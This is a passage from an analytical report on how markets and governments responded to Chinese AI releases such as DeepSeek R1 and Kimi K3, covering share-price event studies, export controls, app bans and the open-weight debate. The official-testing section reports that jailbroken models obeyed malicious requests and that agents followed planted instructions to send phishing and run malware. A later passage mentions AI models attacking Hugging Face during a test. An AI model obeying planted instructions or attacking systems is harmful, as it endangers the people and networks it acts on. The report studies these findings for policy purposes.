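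Taboga also includes futures, traded on cryptocurrency exchanges, that let people bet on the value of the unlisted American laboratories. OpenAI's fell 5.0% and Anthropic's 1.8%. These markets are small, so their prices may not be very informative, but they cast doubt on a much larger estimate. *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026) cites an analyst at the broker IG who said K3 had cut valuation estimates for the two companies by $314 billion. For a 5% fall to amount to $314 billion, the companies would have to have been worth more than $6 trillion together, well above Nvidia's value.

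### Other news in July 2026

Taboga warns that his figures are not estimates of the releases' effects. Both windows were during an earnings season, when many companies report their profits. In July 2026 investors were also reassessing chip shares generally, and the war between the United States and Iran had flared up again. Such news can hide an effect as well as exaggerate it, so he does not treat the falls as upper limits on the releases' effects.

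Chip shares had started falling well before K3. By 17 July, an index of them was down more than 20% from its record in late June, according to *Nasdaq drops 1% after China's latest AI breakthrough rattles tech stocks* (Towfighi and Isidore, 2026). Alphabet fell 4% on 16 July after reports that it was delaying an important AI model, according to the same article. That drop accounts for well over half of Alphabet's loss in Taboga's table.

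The two windows also differ in length. Taboga measures from one closing price to another, so R1's window contains one trading session and K3's contains two, Thursday and Friday. He dates K3 to 16 July, while other accounts date it to the 17th. If both dates are correct, the first in New York time and the second in Beijing time, Moonshot released the model after noon on Thursday in New York, during or after that day's trading session.

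The size of the market reaction depends heavily on whether Thursday's session is included. VietTimes' *Mô hình AI của Trung Quốc gây chấn động* reports that on Friday the S&P 500 fell 1.0% and the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index fell 1.6%. If Taboga's two-day figures are also right, the semiconductor index must have fallen about 4.2% on Thursday, so most of its decline may have come before investors knew about K3. The S&P 500's loss on Friday was only two thirds of its loss on R1's worst day.

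K3's effect on Nvidia disappears after adjusting for the market. With the same assumed β of 1.7, Nvidia would be expected to fall 5.3% when the Nasdaq 100 fell 3.1%, and it fell 4.6%. Its abnormal return was about +0.7%, compared with −11.9% for R1. The market's fall cannot plausibly explain Zhipu's loss, because Zhipu's β would have to be above 11.

K3 may have hurt share prices more in Asia, where investors reacted first. On Friday, Taiwan's main index fell more than 6% and Japan's fell 4%. Vedomosti's *Китайская модель Kimi K3 обрушила акции мировых ИИ-компаний* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that shares in SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell about 9%. But these markets were also reacting to Thursday's fall in American chip shares, so their losses can't be attributed to K3 alone either.

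### Whether Kimi K3 was cheap

Taboga's reading of K3 depends on its price. If K3 had been as cheap for its quality as R1, investors would have had the same reason as in 2025 to expect lower chip sales. He compares K3's prices with those of other models. He also compares the cost of running each model through all the tests in the Artificial Analysis Index, because that cost reflects how many tokens the model uses.

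| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Cost of the full test set | Output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5.00 | $25.00 | $3,753 | 58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 | 69 |
| Kimi K3 | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 | 33 |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 | 177 |
| Grok 4.5 | $2.00 | $6.00 | $640 | 52 |

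K3 cost 57% less to test than Fable 5, a much smaller discount than R1 had relative to o1-preview. It cost more than three times as much as GLM-5.2 or Grok 4.5, which were only slightly weaker, and it was the slowest model in the comparison.

K3 took Zhipu's position as the maker of the best open-weight model, although Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was much cheaper and faster. The same investors had probably paid a lot for that position, since the shares of Zhipu and MiniMax had at one point risen more than sevenfold between their January listings and late April. A share price that depends on a company staying ahead can fall sharply when a competitor takes the lead, even if no customer has left yet.

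Many investors nevertheless treated K3 as a threat to chip sales. Vedomosti reports that they feared Chinese progress would reduce American companies' need for data centres and advanced chips. VietTimes quotes a managing director at Union Bancaire Privée on how chip sales could fall without any gain in efficiency. If American businesses switched to cheaper Chinese models, OpenAI and Anthropic would earn less and have less to spend on chips.

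This complicates Taboga's distinction, because an additional supplier can reduce chip buyers' income and therefore their spending on chips. But running the Chinese models also requires hardware. On Monday, 20 July, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 5.4% in Shanghai. Gary Tan of Allspring Global Investments expected China's push for open-source AI to speed up the use of Chinese models and increase the need for hardware, particularly networking equipment and memory. Investors may have agreed about the new competitor but disagreed about whether it would increase or reduce spending on chips.

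### Studies that adjust for the market

Several researchers have estimated abnormal stock returns around R1's release. The most informative study is Zhao's doctoral dissertation, *Open-source generative AI and firm value* (2026), which examines whether companies that use AI gained from R1. Zhao measured US companies' exposure to generative AI by how often it came up on their earnings calls in 2023 and 2024. Companies with high exposure gained 1.2% relative to those with low exposure.

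*Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025), an earlier draft, uses an event window of 21 to 28 January 2025. It estimates normal returns with a version of the market model that also accounts for differences in returns between small and large companies, and between shares with low and high prices relative to book value. AI providers and their hardware suppliers had an average cumulative abnormal return of −4.6%. This loss is much smaller than Nvidia's because it is averaged over seven large technology companies and every company in the computer and electronics industries.

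Zhao estimates that the 733 high-exposure companies gained about $200 billion, roughly a third of what Nvidia lost in a day. This fits the idea that R1 moved profits from companies that sell AI to those that use it. The gain was larger at companies short of money and at companies with secrets to protect. These companies could benefit most from a cheap model that runs on their own computers.

Donald Trump took office on the day DeepSeek released R1, so Zhao also tested whether talk of tariffs on earnings calls predicted the same gains, and found that it did not. The high-exposure companies also had not outperformed in the six trading days before the release. These checks make politics an unlikely explanation, but some investors may just have moved money from chip shares into software companies. The high-exposure companies kept their gains over the following month, which suggests that the gains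 did not come only from short-lived enthusiasm.

Li (2025), in *Impact of the DeepSeek-R1 Model Launch on the Value of Chinese AI*, studied 152 companies listed on mainland Chinese exchanges. Li estimated their normal returns from the period between 140 and 20 trading days before the 20 January release, using the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, as the market benchmark. Over the release day and the next ten trading days, the average cumulative abnormal return was +5.9%. The 38 companies that supply computing power gained 15.1%, and the 99 that build AI applications gained 4.9%.

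Chinese suppliers of computing power appeared to rise on the same news that pushed Nvidia down. A successful Chinese model could well have made investors expect more orders for Chinese hardware. Li describes the results as consistent, but they depend heavily on which index is used to measure the market. When Li used the CSI 1000, which covers smaller companies, the average gain over all 152 companies shrank to 1.1%, and the 20-day average changed from a gain of 3.6% to a loss of 4.2%.

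Li's tests also overstate the statistical significance of the results. For the ten-day result, Li reports 1,672 observations (152 companies times 11 days). The values for one company are not independent, and if they are nearly identical, the t-statistics (each estimate divided by its standard error) are too large by a factor of about √11, or 3.3. Correcting for this would reduce the t-statistic for the first index from 15.2 to 4.6, which is still significant, but the one for the CSI 1000 would fall from 3.0 to 0.9, which is not. All the companies also share one event date, so other news could have moved many of them together.

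*Silicon Disruption* (2025) also found a significantly negative reaction among US semiconductor shares, and a stronger effect on specialised AI companies than on larger ones. This resembles Taboga's contrast between Chinese laboratories and conglomerates in 2026, although the companies are different.

### DeepSeek V4 as a comparison

DeepSeek released V4 on Friday, 24 April 2026, and technology shares did not fall globally. *DeepSeek's new AI model does not impress markets in fast-changing industry* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that stock markets in South Korea and Taiwan, which depend heavily on chipmakers, reached new highs the following Monday. One analyst said investors had already priced in the "wow factor" of 2025. Another said share prices now allowed for the arrival of new competitors.

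etnet's *AI大模型概念股｜DeepSeek新模型大減價，MINIMAX智譜獲大行力撐照樣急跌，可以點部署？* (2026) reports that shares in DeepSeek's Chinese rivals Zhipu and MiniMax each fell 9% on the Friday. DeepSeek then cut V4 Pro's price by 75% until 5 May, lowering the output price from 24 yuan to 6 yuan per million tokens. By midday on Monday, MiniMax had fallen another 10% and Zhipu another 3%.

V4 is useful for judging K3 because it came out in a calmer market. It was cheap, and DeepSeek had adapted it to Huawei's chips, so investors had at least two reasons to worry about Nvidia. They sold shares in DeepSeek's Chinese competitors instead. This supports Taboga's view that a new Chinese model now mainly threatens companies selling similar models, and it makes it more likely that the other news of July 2026 caused the fall in chip shares. But V4 was weaker relative to its rivals than K3, so the calm reaction to V4 does not prove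 that investors would have taken K3 calmly in a quiet week.

Investors may have been calm about V4 because they had learned from R1, or because spending on AI was rising so fast that another cheap model seemed unimportant. By then, large American technology companies planned to invest about $650 billion in 2026, according to *China's DeepSeek unveils new flagship AI model a year after breakthrough* (Bloomberg).

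### Demand for computing after R1

Chip sales did not fall as investors had feared in January 2025. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion to $82 billion in the year to April 2026, according to Taboga. Its loss of $590 billion, or 17%, implies that the company was worth about $2.9 trillion after its shares fell. The shares have since recovered. At its lowest point on 17 July 2026, Nvidia was worth $4.86 trillion, 40% more than before R1.

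Taboga explains this with the Jevons paradox, named after an economist who observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Demand for computing is the number of tokens people use multiplied by the computing needed for each one. If the computing per token falls to a tenth but people use 14 times as many tokens, total demand rises by 40%. Reasoning models and agents also use far more tokens per task than earlier chatbots.

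His OpenRouter data show how quickly use has grown.

| Week beginning | All models, trillion tokens | Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | Their share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

Total use on OpenRouter grew about 110-fold in 18 months. Lower prices cannot explain all of that growth, because the models also became much better and OpenRouter attracted more customers. Nvidia's revenue might have grown as much, or more, if DeepSeek had never released R1.

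The fall in the American laboratories' share of tokens also overstates how much revenue they lost. Taboga cites a 2025 study of OpenRouter in which closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones $0.23. At those prices, the four laboratories' traffic in July 2026 would have brought in about $25 million a week and all other traffic about $10 million. The four would have received about 70% of the money with 23% of the tokens. This estimate is rough because prices have changed since the study and the other traffic includes some closed models.

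Some customers switched to Chinese models, including the start-up Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars. This weakens a Morningstar analyst's argument that the July selloff in Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft was "misplaced" because American companies would not adopt Chinese open-weight models to save money. He may still have been right about those shares, since all three companies have large businesses beyond selling models.

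Moonshot paused new subscriptions after K3 because it lacked computing power. This also suggests that computing power was still scarce, and it gives little reason to think the world needs fewer chips. The pause gave Moonshot's rivals some time to respond.

### Whether the falls were mistakes

Nvidia's recovery makes the fall of January 2025 look like a mistake, but a fair price can fall and then recover. Suppose that after R1 there was really one chance in three that efficient models would halve Nvidia's value, and two chances in three that nothing would change. If the shares had been worth 100, their fair price was

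(2/3 × 100) + (1/3 × 50) = 83

That is a fall of 17%. Two times out of three, the danger would pass and the shares would return to 100. People would then say that investors had panicked, although 83 had been the correct price.

A small drop in expected growth can cause a fall of that size, even without such a dramatic danger. A simple formula values a share at D/(r − g), where D is next year's dividend, r is the yearly return investors demand and g is the long-run yearly growth they expect. If r is 10%, lowering g from 7% to 6.4% reduces the value by 17%. In January 2025, AI share prices depended on expectations of many years of rapid growth, so a small doubt about that growth could have a large effect.

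Shares of chip companies and utilities fell, while those of Meta and many companies that use AI rose. This pattern suggests that investors gave some thought to which companies the news would hurt, rather than selling in blind panic. But they could have identified the losers correctly and still overestimated the losses.

The best evidence that markets overreacted is that little of the information was new and V3's training cost was roughly on trend. An analyst whose forecast of chip sales already assumed that AI would become much cheaper each year had little reason to change it. The reaction would make more sense if most investors had not assumed this. In that case, earlier share prices were too high, and the fall corrected part of the error.

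*Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff* (Confino, 2025) reported that by the next day Wall Street analysts were calling the reaction overdone. They turned out to be right about demand, but they could not have known then how much computing people would use in 2026. In April 2026, JPMorgan likewise called the fall in Zhipu and MiniMax shares after V4 an overreaction. Three months later, Zhipu lost more than a third of its value in two trading sessions, so the danger from competitors was real.

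The speed of a recovery is better evidence of overreaction than the recovery itself. If prices rebound within days without new information, the original fall was probably too large, but if they rise over many months as sales figures come in, investors may simply be learning that the danger has passed. Towfighi and Isidore write that the broader US stock market recovered quickly from the R1 selloff, which points to some overreaction there. Most of the evidence that demand for Nvidia's chips would keep growing came much later.

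Chip shares probably fell too far after R1, though investors had good reason to sell some of them. Nvidia's fall after K3 leaves much less to explain, because it was no larger than the wider market's movement would predict. Whether Zhipu's fall was too large depends on how long a laboratory can keep customers without the best open-weight model. Even when investors price such risks correctly, most of what they fear should not happen, so it would take many more than these three releases to show that they habitually overreact.

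## How governments responded

Investors reacted to R1 within a week and to Kimi K3 within a day or two. Governments could take some steps almost as quickly, such as removing an app from their own employees' phones, but chip rules and laws took months or years. Officials may have planned a measure long before the release it seems to answer, so its timing alone is weak evidence that the release prompted it. What officials were already working on and the reasons they gave can help establish the connection.

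### Bans on official use

Governments responded to R1 most quickly by banning their staff from using DeepSeek. Within about two weeks of the release, an administrator of the US House of Representatives told congressional offices that DeepSeek was under review and not authorised for official use, according to Mok. Texas banned it from state-issued devices on 31 January 2025, and New York and Virginia followed in February. On 4 February, Australia's Department of Home Affairs ordered federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and devices. The Czech government banned DeepSeek from public administration in July, after a warning from its cybersecurity agency.

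R1 prompted the early bans by drawing attention to an app that few officials had heard of. But many governments had already removed TikTok from official phones, so they had a procedure ready. Their concerns had little to do with R1's capabilities. DeepSeek's privacy policy said it stored users' data in China, and the security company Wiz found an unprotected DeepSeek database that contained chat histories. Both problems would have been just as serious with a weaker chatbot if enough people had used it, so reaching first place in the App Store probably did more to bring about the bans than R1's benchmark scores did.

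Privacy regulators moved at a similar speed. Italy's regulator opened an inquiry, and DeepSeek's app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores a day later, though the regulator did not confirm that it had ordered the removal. South Korea suspended new downloads on 15 February and allowed them again on 28 April, after DeepSeek changed its privacy terms.

These measures did not stop people from running R1 itself. The search company Perplexity hosted R1 on servers in the United States and Europe, and Microsoft added it to its cloud service. Users of these versions did not have to send their data to China, although the model could still give censored answers.

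US lawmakers have tried to turn such bans into general rules. The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in June 2025, would stop federal agencies from using AI made by companies controlled by China and certain other countries. It had not passed by August 2026. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two later proposals that reach further. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October 2026, would also cover software built on Chinese models, so an American company could lose its federal customers even if it ran the model on its own computers.

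The other proposal is a section of the Senate's annual defence bill. It names ten Chinese developers, including Moonshot, MiniMax and Xiaomi, and covers models substantially derived from theirs by fine-tuning or distillation. Officials would have to decide how much retraining makes a model a new one, and the amount of retraining is hard to measure from outside. Neither proposal had become law by mid-October. The basic idea was more than a year old, so Kimi K3 can't have inspired it, but the long list of developers reflects how many credible Chinese suppliers there were by then.

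### Chip controls after R1

Soon after R1's release, the Carnegie Endowment pointed out that the Biden administration had announced a series of new chip controls in its last few months. One of them, the AI Diffusion Rule, came out days before R1 and would have limited exports of AI chips to much of the world. Policymakers in Washington were already arguing about export controls when R1 appeared, and both sides could cite it to support their positions.

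Critics said R1 showed that the export controls had failed or even backfired. Ben Thompson argued that DeepSeek would probably have used a larger cluster of better chips, the easier option, if it could have bought them. Because it couldn't, he argued, it worked on getting more out of weaker hardware, which American laboratories had not needed to do because they could buy more from Nvidia. Muffett quotes this passage approvingly in *DeepSeek FAQ* and sees DeepSeek's success as a consequence of the controls.

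Supporters of the export controls replied that DeepSeek had trained V3 on chips it bought before the US restricted them. On this view, the controls needed more time or stricter rules. Mok adds that DeepSeek named chips as its main constraint.

Both accounts of DeepSeek's behaviour can be true, because a chip shortage can push a company to become more efficient and still leave it with less computing power than it wants. The critics' conclusion also requires that the efficiency gains made up for the missing chips. DeepSeek published its methods, so American laboratories could use them on far more hardware. China's growing lag during the rest of 2025 fits the supporters' view somewhat better, but it is weak evidence because the chip rules changed several times that year.

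Thompson compared R1 with Huawei's Mate 60 Pro, the phone that shocked Washington in 2023, and said an overwrought American reaction to the phone had led to wider chip controls. The comparison suggests that officials surprised by a release may tighten rules over something specialists had known for a year.

Another justification for the wider controls of October 2023, though, was that they closed the loophole that had let DeepSeek buy the H800s it used for V3. Officials would have hindered DeepSeek more by closing it a year earlier, without waiting for a shock.

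After R1, debate shifted to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia could still sell to China. The H20 was poor for training models but good for running them, and reasoning models need a lot of computing power when they run. Within days of the market crash, Bloomberg reported that Trump administration officials were considering restrictions on the chip. Mok warned that Chinese companies would stockpile H20s while officials decided.

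The administration imposed a licence requirement in April 2025, almost three months after R1's release. Stratechery concluded that Nvidia would apparently never be allowed to sell AI chips to China again. The administration reversed the requirement in July during trade talks, and late in the year it approved sales of the H200, a much stronger chip.

R1 probably sped up the H20 restriction, because it made obvious how useful the chip was for reasoning models. But the tightening did not last. Less than a year after R1's release, Nvidia had permission to sell China better chips than it could at the time. Trade relations affected export policy more than anything Washington had learned about DeepSeek.

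### Chip controls after Kimi K3

On 16 November 2026, four months after the release of Kimi K3, the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting Chinese companies' access to rented chips abroad. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, by The Vanguard USA (2026), says the rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world that give Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure of chip power used in US export law. This limit is equivalent to about 750 H100 chips. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives it as about 330 chips because that figure is for newer chips, each about twice as powerful as an H100.

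The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for some American companies. Operators that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and the department will decide case by case, as VOA reported in December. Moonshot has been looking for more capacity in Europe, according to The Business Times, but European data centres are subject to the same limit. One person familiar with the company estimated that Kimi K4 could slip to mid-2027.

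The idea predated K3. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman, introduced the Remote Access Security Act in 2025, and the House passed it in January 2026. The US government also began requiring licences in May for chip purchases by Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.

The rule's immediate trigger was a scandal at Nvidia. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive the week before the rule, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal. Rush Doshi, a China adviser in the Biden White House, also said the scandal had driven the rule.

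Conflict within the Trump administration also affected its response. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said the Commerce Department was late in restricting exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. The rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, according to the Commerce bureau that issued it.

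A rule this detailed takes more than a week to write, so officials had probably started before Huang resigned. K3 may have encouraged them. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, had accused Moonshot of using servers with restricted Nvidia chips, which made K3 an example of the problem. But when the rule came out, John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, praised it for closing loopholes that China had exploited "for years" and did not mention K3 (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). On the public evidence, K3 was one argument for a rule that already had strong support, and the scandal determined when the rule was issued.

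The same rule that tightened controls also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, which no one had ever enforced. On the day of the announcement, Trump said selling China less advanced chips was "a good thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. He left that day for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping. China's Foreign Ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two countries and threatened unspecified countermeasures.

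### Official testing

American officials had no published CAISI evaluation to rely on when they first responded to R1. CAISI has become much faster since then.

| Model | Release | CAISI's results | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 20 January 2025 | 30 September 2025 | 253 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 12 December 2025 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | 7 |
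| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026, with UK AISI | 7 |

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 required CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, so this testing was already part of its job when K3 was released. The release of R1 was probably one reason the plan included this requirement. CAISI tested K3 only on hacking, which made it easier to report quickly.

CAISI's first report tested security as well as capability. With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. AI agents built on that model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. In simulations, these agents sent phishing emails and ran malware. The results gave governments a better reason for caution than those behind the first bans, at least for AI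 agents.

Lutnick drew a broader conclusion from the report, saying that DeepSeek's weakness showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The security results partly support this, but they concern particular models, and a developer's nationality does not make its models easy to hijack. CAISI also found that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January 2025, which suggests that many developers were not deterred.

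Later reports included results that did not fit a simple warning. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but much less so in English. In its first month on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, it received only a tenth as many downloads as R1 had in its first month. Officials worried about the spread of Chinese models therefore had little reason to assume that every strong release would spread as widely as R1.

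Axios reported that lag estimates had reassured American policymakers, citing CAISI's figure of eight months for V4. That reassurance gave way to alarm when K3 seemed to contradict the estimates. CAISI had measured V4 correctly by its own method, but people had treated one model's lag as a lasting safety margin.

Both sides in Washington could cite the K3 assessment. K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking, which weakened the case for an emergency ban. But UK AISI and CAISI also found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and judged it capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. They published the assessment four days before Moonshot planned to release the weights, which would let users retrain the model to remove any safeguards.

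### The debate over restricting Chinese models

K3 revived a debate that had already reached the top of the administration. In 2025, the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI laboratories on its Entity List, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). American companies need a licence to export to anyone on the list, and could also find it hard to use a listed laboratory's technology. In June 2026, a month before K3, an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*.

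On 20 July, four days after K3's release, Axios reported that parts of the administration wanted to revive plans for what would amount to a ban on Chinese AI. Officials were also considering procurement rules and cybersecurity warnings that would discourage companies from using Chinese models. Herald Business' *US startups push back against Trump on Chinese AI ban* reports that senior officials discussed the matter that night, though Politico's sources said they did not seriously consider an outright ban. The next day, Bessent said the government could sanction Chinese companies for stealing intellectual property.

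On 22 July Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop K3 (Exame, *'Imposto sobre IA'*, 2026). Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from changes to its design. Fable 5 had been publicly available for only 37 days when K3 came out, so Moonshot could have used Fable's answers in post-training but could hardly have built the whole model from them.

Also on 22 July, the Little Tech Association, a group of about 200 American technology companies, asked the administration not to restrict access to Chinese open-weight models. It argued that copies would spread anyway and proposed stricter requirements only for government systems and critical infrastructure. One of its members, Suhail Doshi, said a ban would immediately force hundreds of companies to shut down. The group also cited a survey in which nearly half of the start-ups said they ran most of their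 products on open-weight models. Nobody had independently checked the survey, and it did not show how many of those models were Chinese or how hard they would be to replace.

Two days later, larger companies published their own letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Microsoft (2026) and its co-signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They conceded that a developer cannot recall published weights or easily trace modified copies. But they argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that reliance on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They also asked officials not to confuse ordinary distillation with theft.

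The signatories had a recent example to support their argument about defence. That month, OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face during a test that went wrong. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with Fable 5, but Fable's safeguards could not distinguish the company's defensive work from an attack. It then used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and contained the attack quickly, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*. This is good evidence that an open model can be useful in an emergency, but not that the model has to be Chinese.

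The letter never mentions China, so companies that wanted to keep using Chinese models could sign it alongside others that mainly wanted to protect American open ones. About two dozen companies signed at first, and more than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August. Fortune (2026) describes the group as led by Nvidia and Microsoft. Both had commercial reasons to sign, since Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model and Microsoft rents out open models through its cloud.

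OpenAI signed the letter later, but Anthropic is not on the list of signatories. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a New York Times report that both companies were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models. Just before the letter came out, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he had not taken part in any talks with the administration about a ban. The Times also reported that the White House preferred to ban particular models on security grounds.

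By mid-October the administration had not put any Chinese laboratory on the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou. American companies had taken their own measures against it. Anthropic said that new safeguards had cut the amount of reasoning others could extract from its models by 90% to 99%. David Sacks, who had been Trump's AI adviser, suggested that such defences made government action less necessary. The November rule restricted which chips Chinese companies could rent and did not limit which models Americans could download.

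This outcome fits an argument that Khawam (2026) had made in September in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. Developers lose control of weights once they publish them, so export controls can work only at certain points, and chips are an obvious one. K3 intensified the debate about models, but the rules that followed were about hardware, and K3 may not have contributed to them.

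### China's response

The China Week's *Chinese AI is coming* (2025) records that Liang Wenfeng attended a government briefing with Premier Li Qiang on the day of R1's release. DeepSeek was not yet famous. Praise from state media followed a week later, after the foreign reaction. According to ChinaTalk, China Daily called it "a historical moment" for a Chinese model to surpass ChatGPT in the United States.

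On 17 February 2025, Liang was among the business leaders who met Xi Jinping in Beijing. R1 probably earned him the invitation, but the meeting was meant to reassure private business in general. DeepSeek's fame also brought restrictions. Press reports in early 2025 said that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports and that officials had advised leading AI researchers not to travel to the United States. State support for the industry is harder to attribute to R1. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, which aims to spread AI through the economy, expanded a programme announced in March 2024, before R1's release.

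After K3's release, Chinese official media at first defended open access. *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (Zhang, 2026), a Global Times article, quotes Chinese experts who said an American ban would not stop China's progress. Three months later, Beijing proposed restrictions of its own.

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's list of controlled exports. Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that 23 of them concern AI. The thresholds for models include 10^26 training operations, two trillion parameters and a global top-ten ranking on relevant leaderboards. Foreigners could still use the models through websites, apps and paid developer access.

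If meeting one threshold is enough, the controls would cover K3, because its 2.8 trillion parameters and third place on the Artificial Analysis Index would meet two. If a model has to meet all three, K3 probably falls outside the controls, because reaching the computing threshold would have taken far more training text than developers usually report using. The final wording could therefore determine whether Chinese laboratories can keep publishing their best weights.

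The ministries also required companies to register exports of the listed technologies immediately, before the rules were final. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the list and suggests Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license. The public could comment until 15 November.

It is unclear whether the draft has influenced companies. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in early November, when the registration requirement was already in force. Alibaba released the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen4-Max on 16 November but kept its weights closed. The draft may have contributed to that decision, but Alibaba had already been selling its largest models only as a service for years.

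K3 may have helped persuade Beijing that its best models were worth controlling. The ministries had previously used the same list mainly for technologies in which China leads, such as rare-earth processing. A Chinese language model would have seemed out of place there in January 2025. But the draft also covers solar cells and gene therapies, which suggests a wider export policy in which K3 was at most one consideration.

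### Acting on a first impression

Australia banned DeepSeek's app and South Korea suspended it within four weeks of R1's release, mainly because of concerns about what might happen to users' data. South Korea lifted its suspension after ten weeks. Australia's ban was still in force when the Czech government adopted a similar one five months later.

Australia's ban on DeepSeek protected government data while nobody yet knew how DeepSeek handled it. Civil servants lost little, because they could use other chatbots. The reason for the ban did not depend on how good R1 was, so it still applied after opinions of R1 cooled.

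South Korea's measure affected the general public, so each week it lasted caused more disruption. The regulator limited that disruption by stopping only new downloads and letting existing users continue. The suspension also gave DeepSeek a reason to change its privacy terms. The regulator lifted it after obtaining the changes it wanted, so lifting it was not an admission of error.

A simple calculation shows why the size of the cost matters so much. Suppose there is a probability p that a model is dangerous. A temporary restriction then prevents harm worth H, and if the model is harmless, the restriction imposes a needless cost C. Acting at once is worthwhile if pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which means

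p > C / (C + H)

If the possible harm is ten times the cost, as it might be for an app on officials' phones, a 10% chance of danger is enough to justify a ban. If harm and cost are equal, the danger has to be more likely than not. A ban on Chinese models throughout the American economy would cost much more than Australia's measure, so it needs much better evidence.

Evidence about a new model's capabilities can arrive quickly. Within a week of K3's release, UK AISI and CAISI had found that it was far behind the best American models at hacking, and within two months several newer models had overtaken it in the general rankings. A government that banned K3 in response to the first headlines would have acted on its most flattering results. But waiting also has a drawback, because restricting downloads is much less effective once the weights have been widely copied. Moonshot planned to publish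 K3's weights 11 days after launch, which left time for a seven-day test. If a laboratory publishes the weights on launch day, as DeepSeek did with R1, governments will have no time to test the model before the weights are public.
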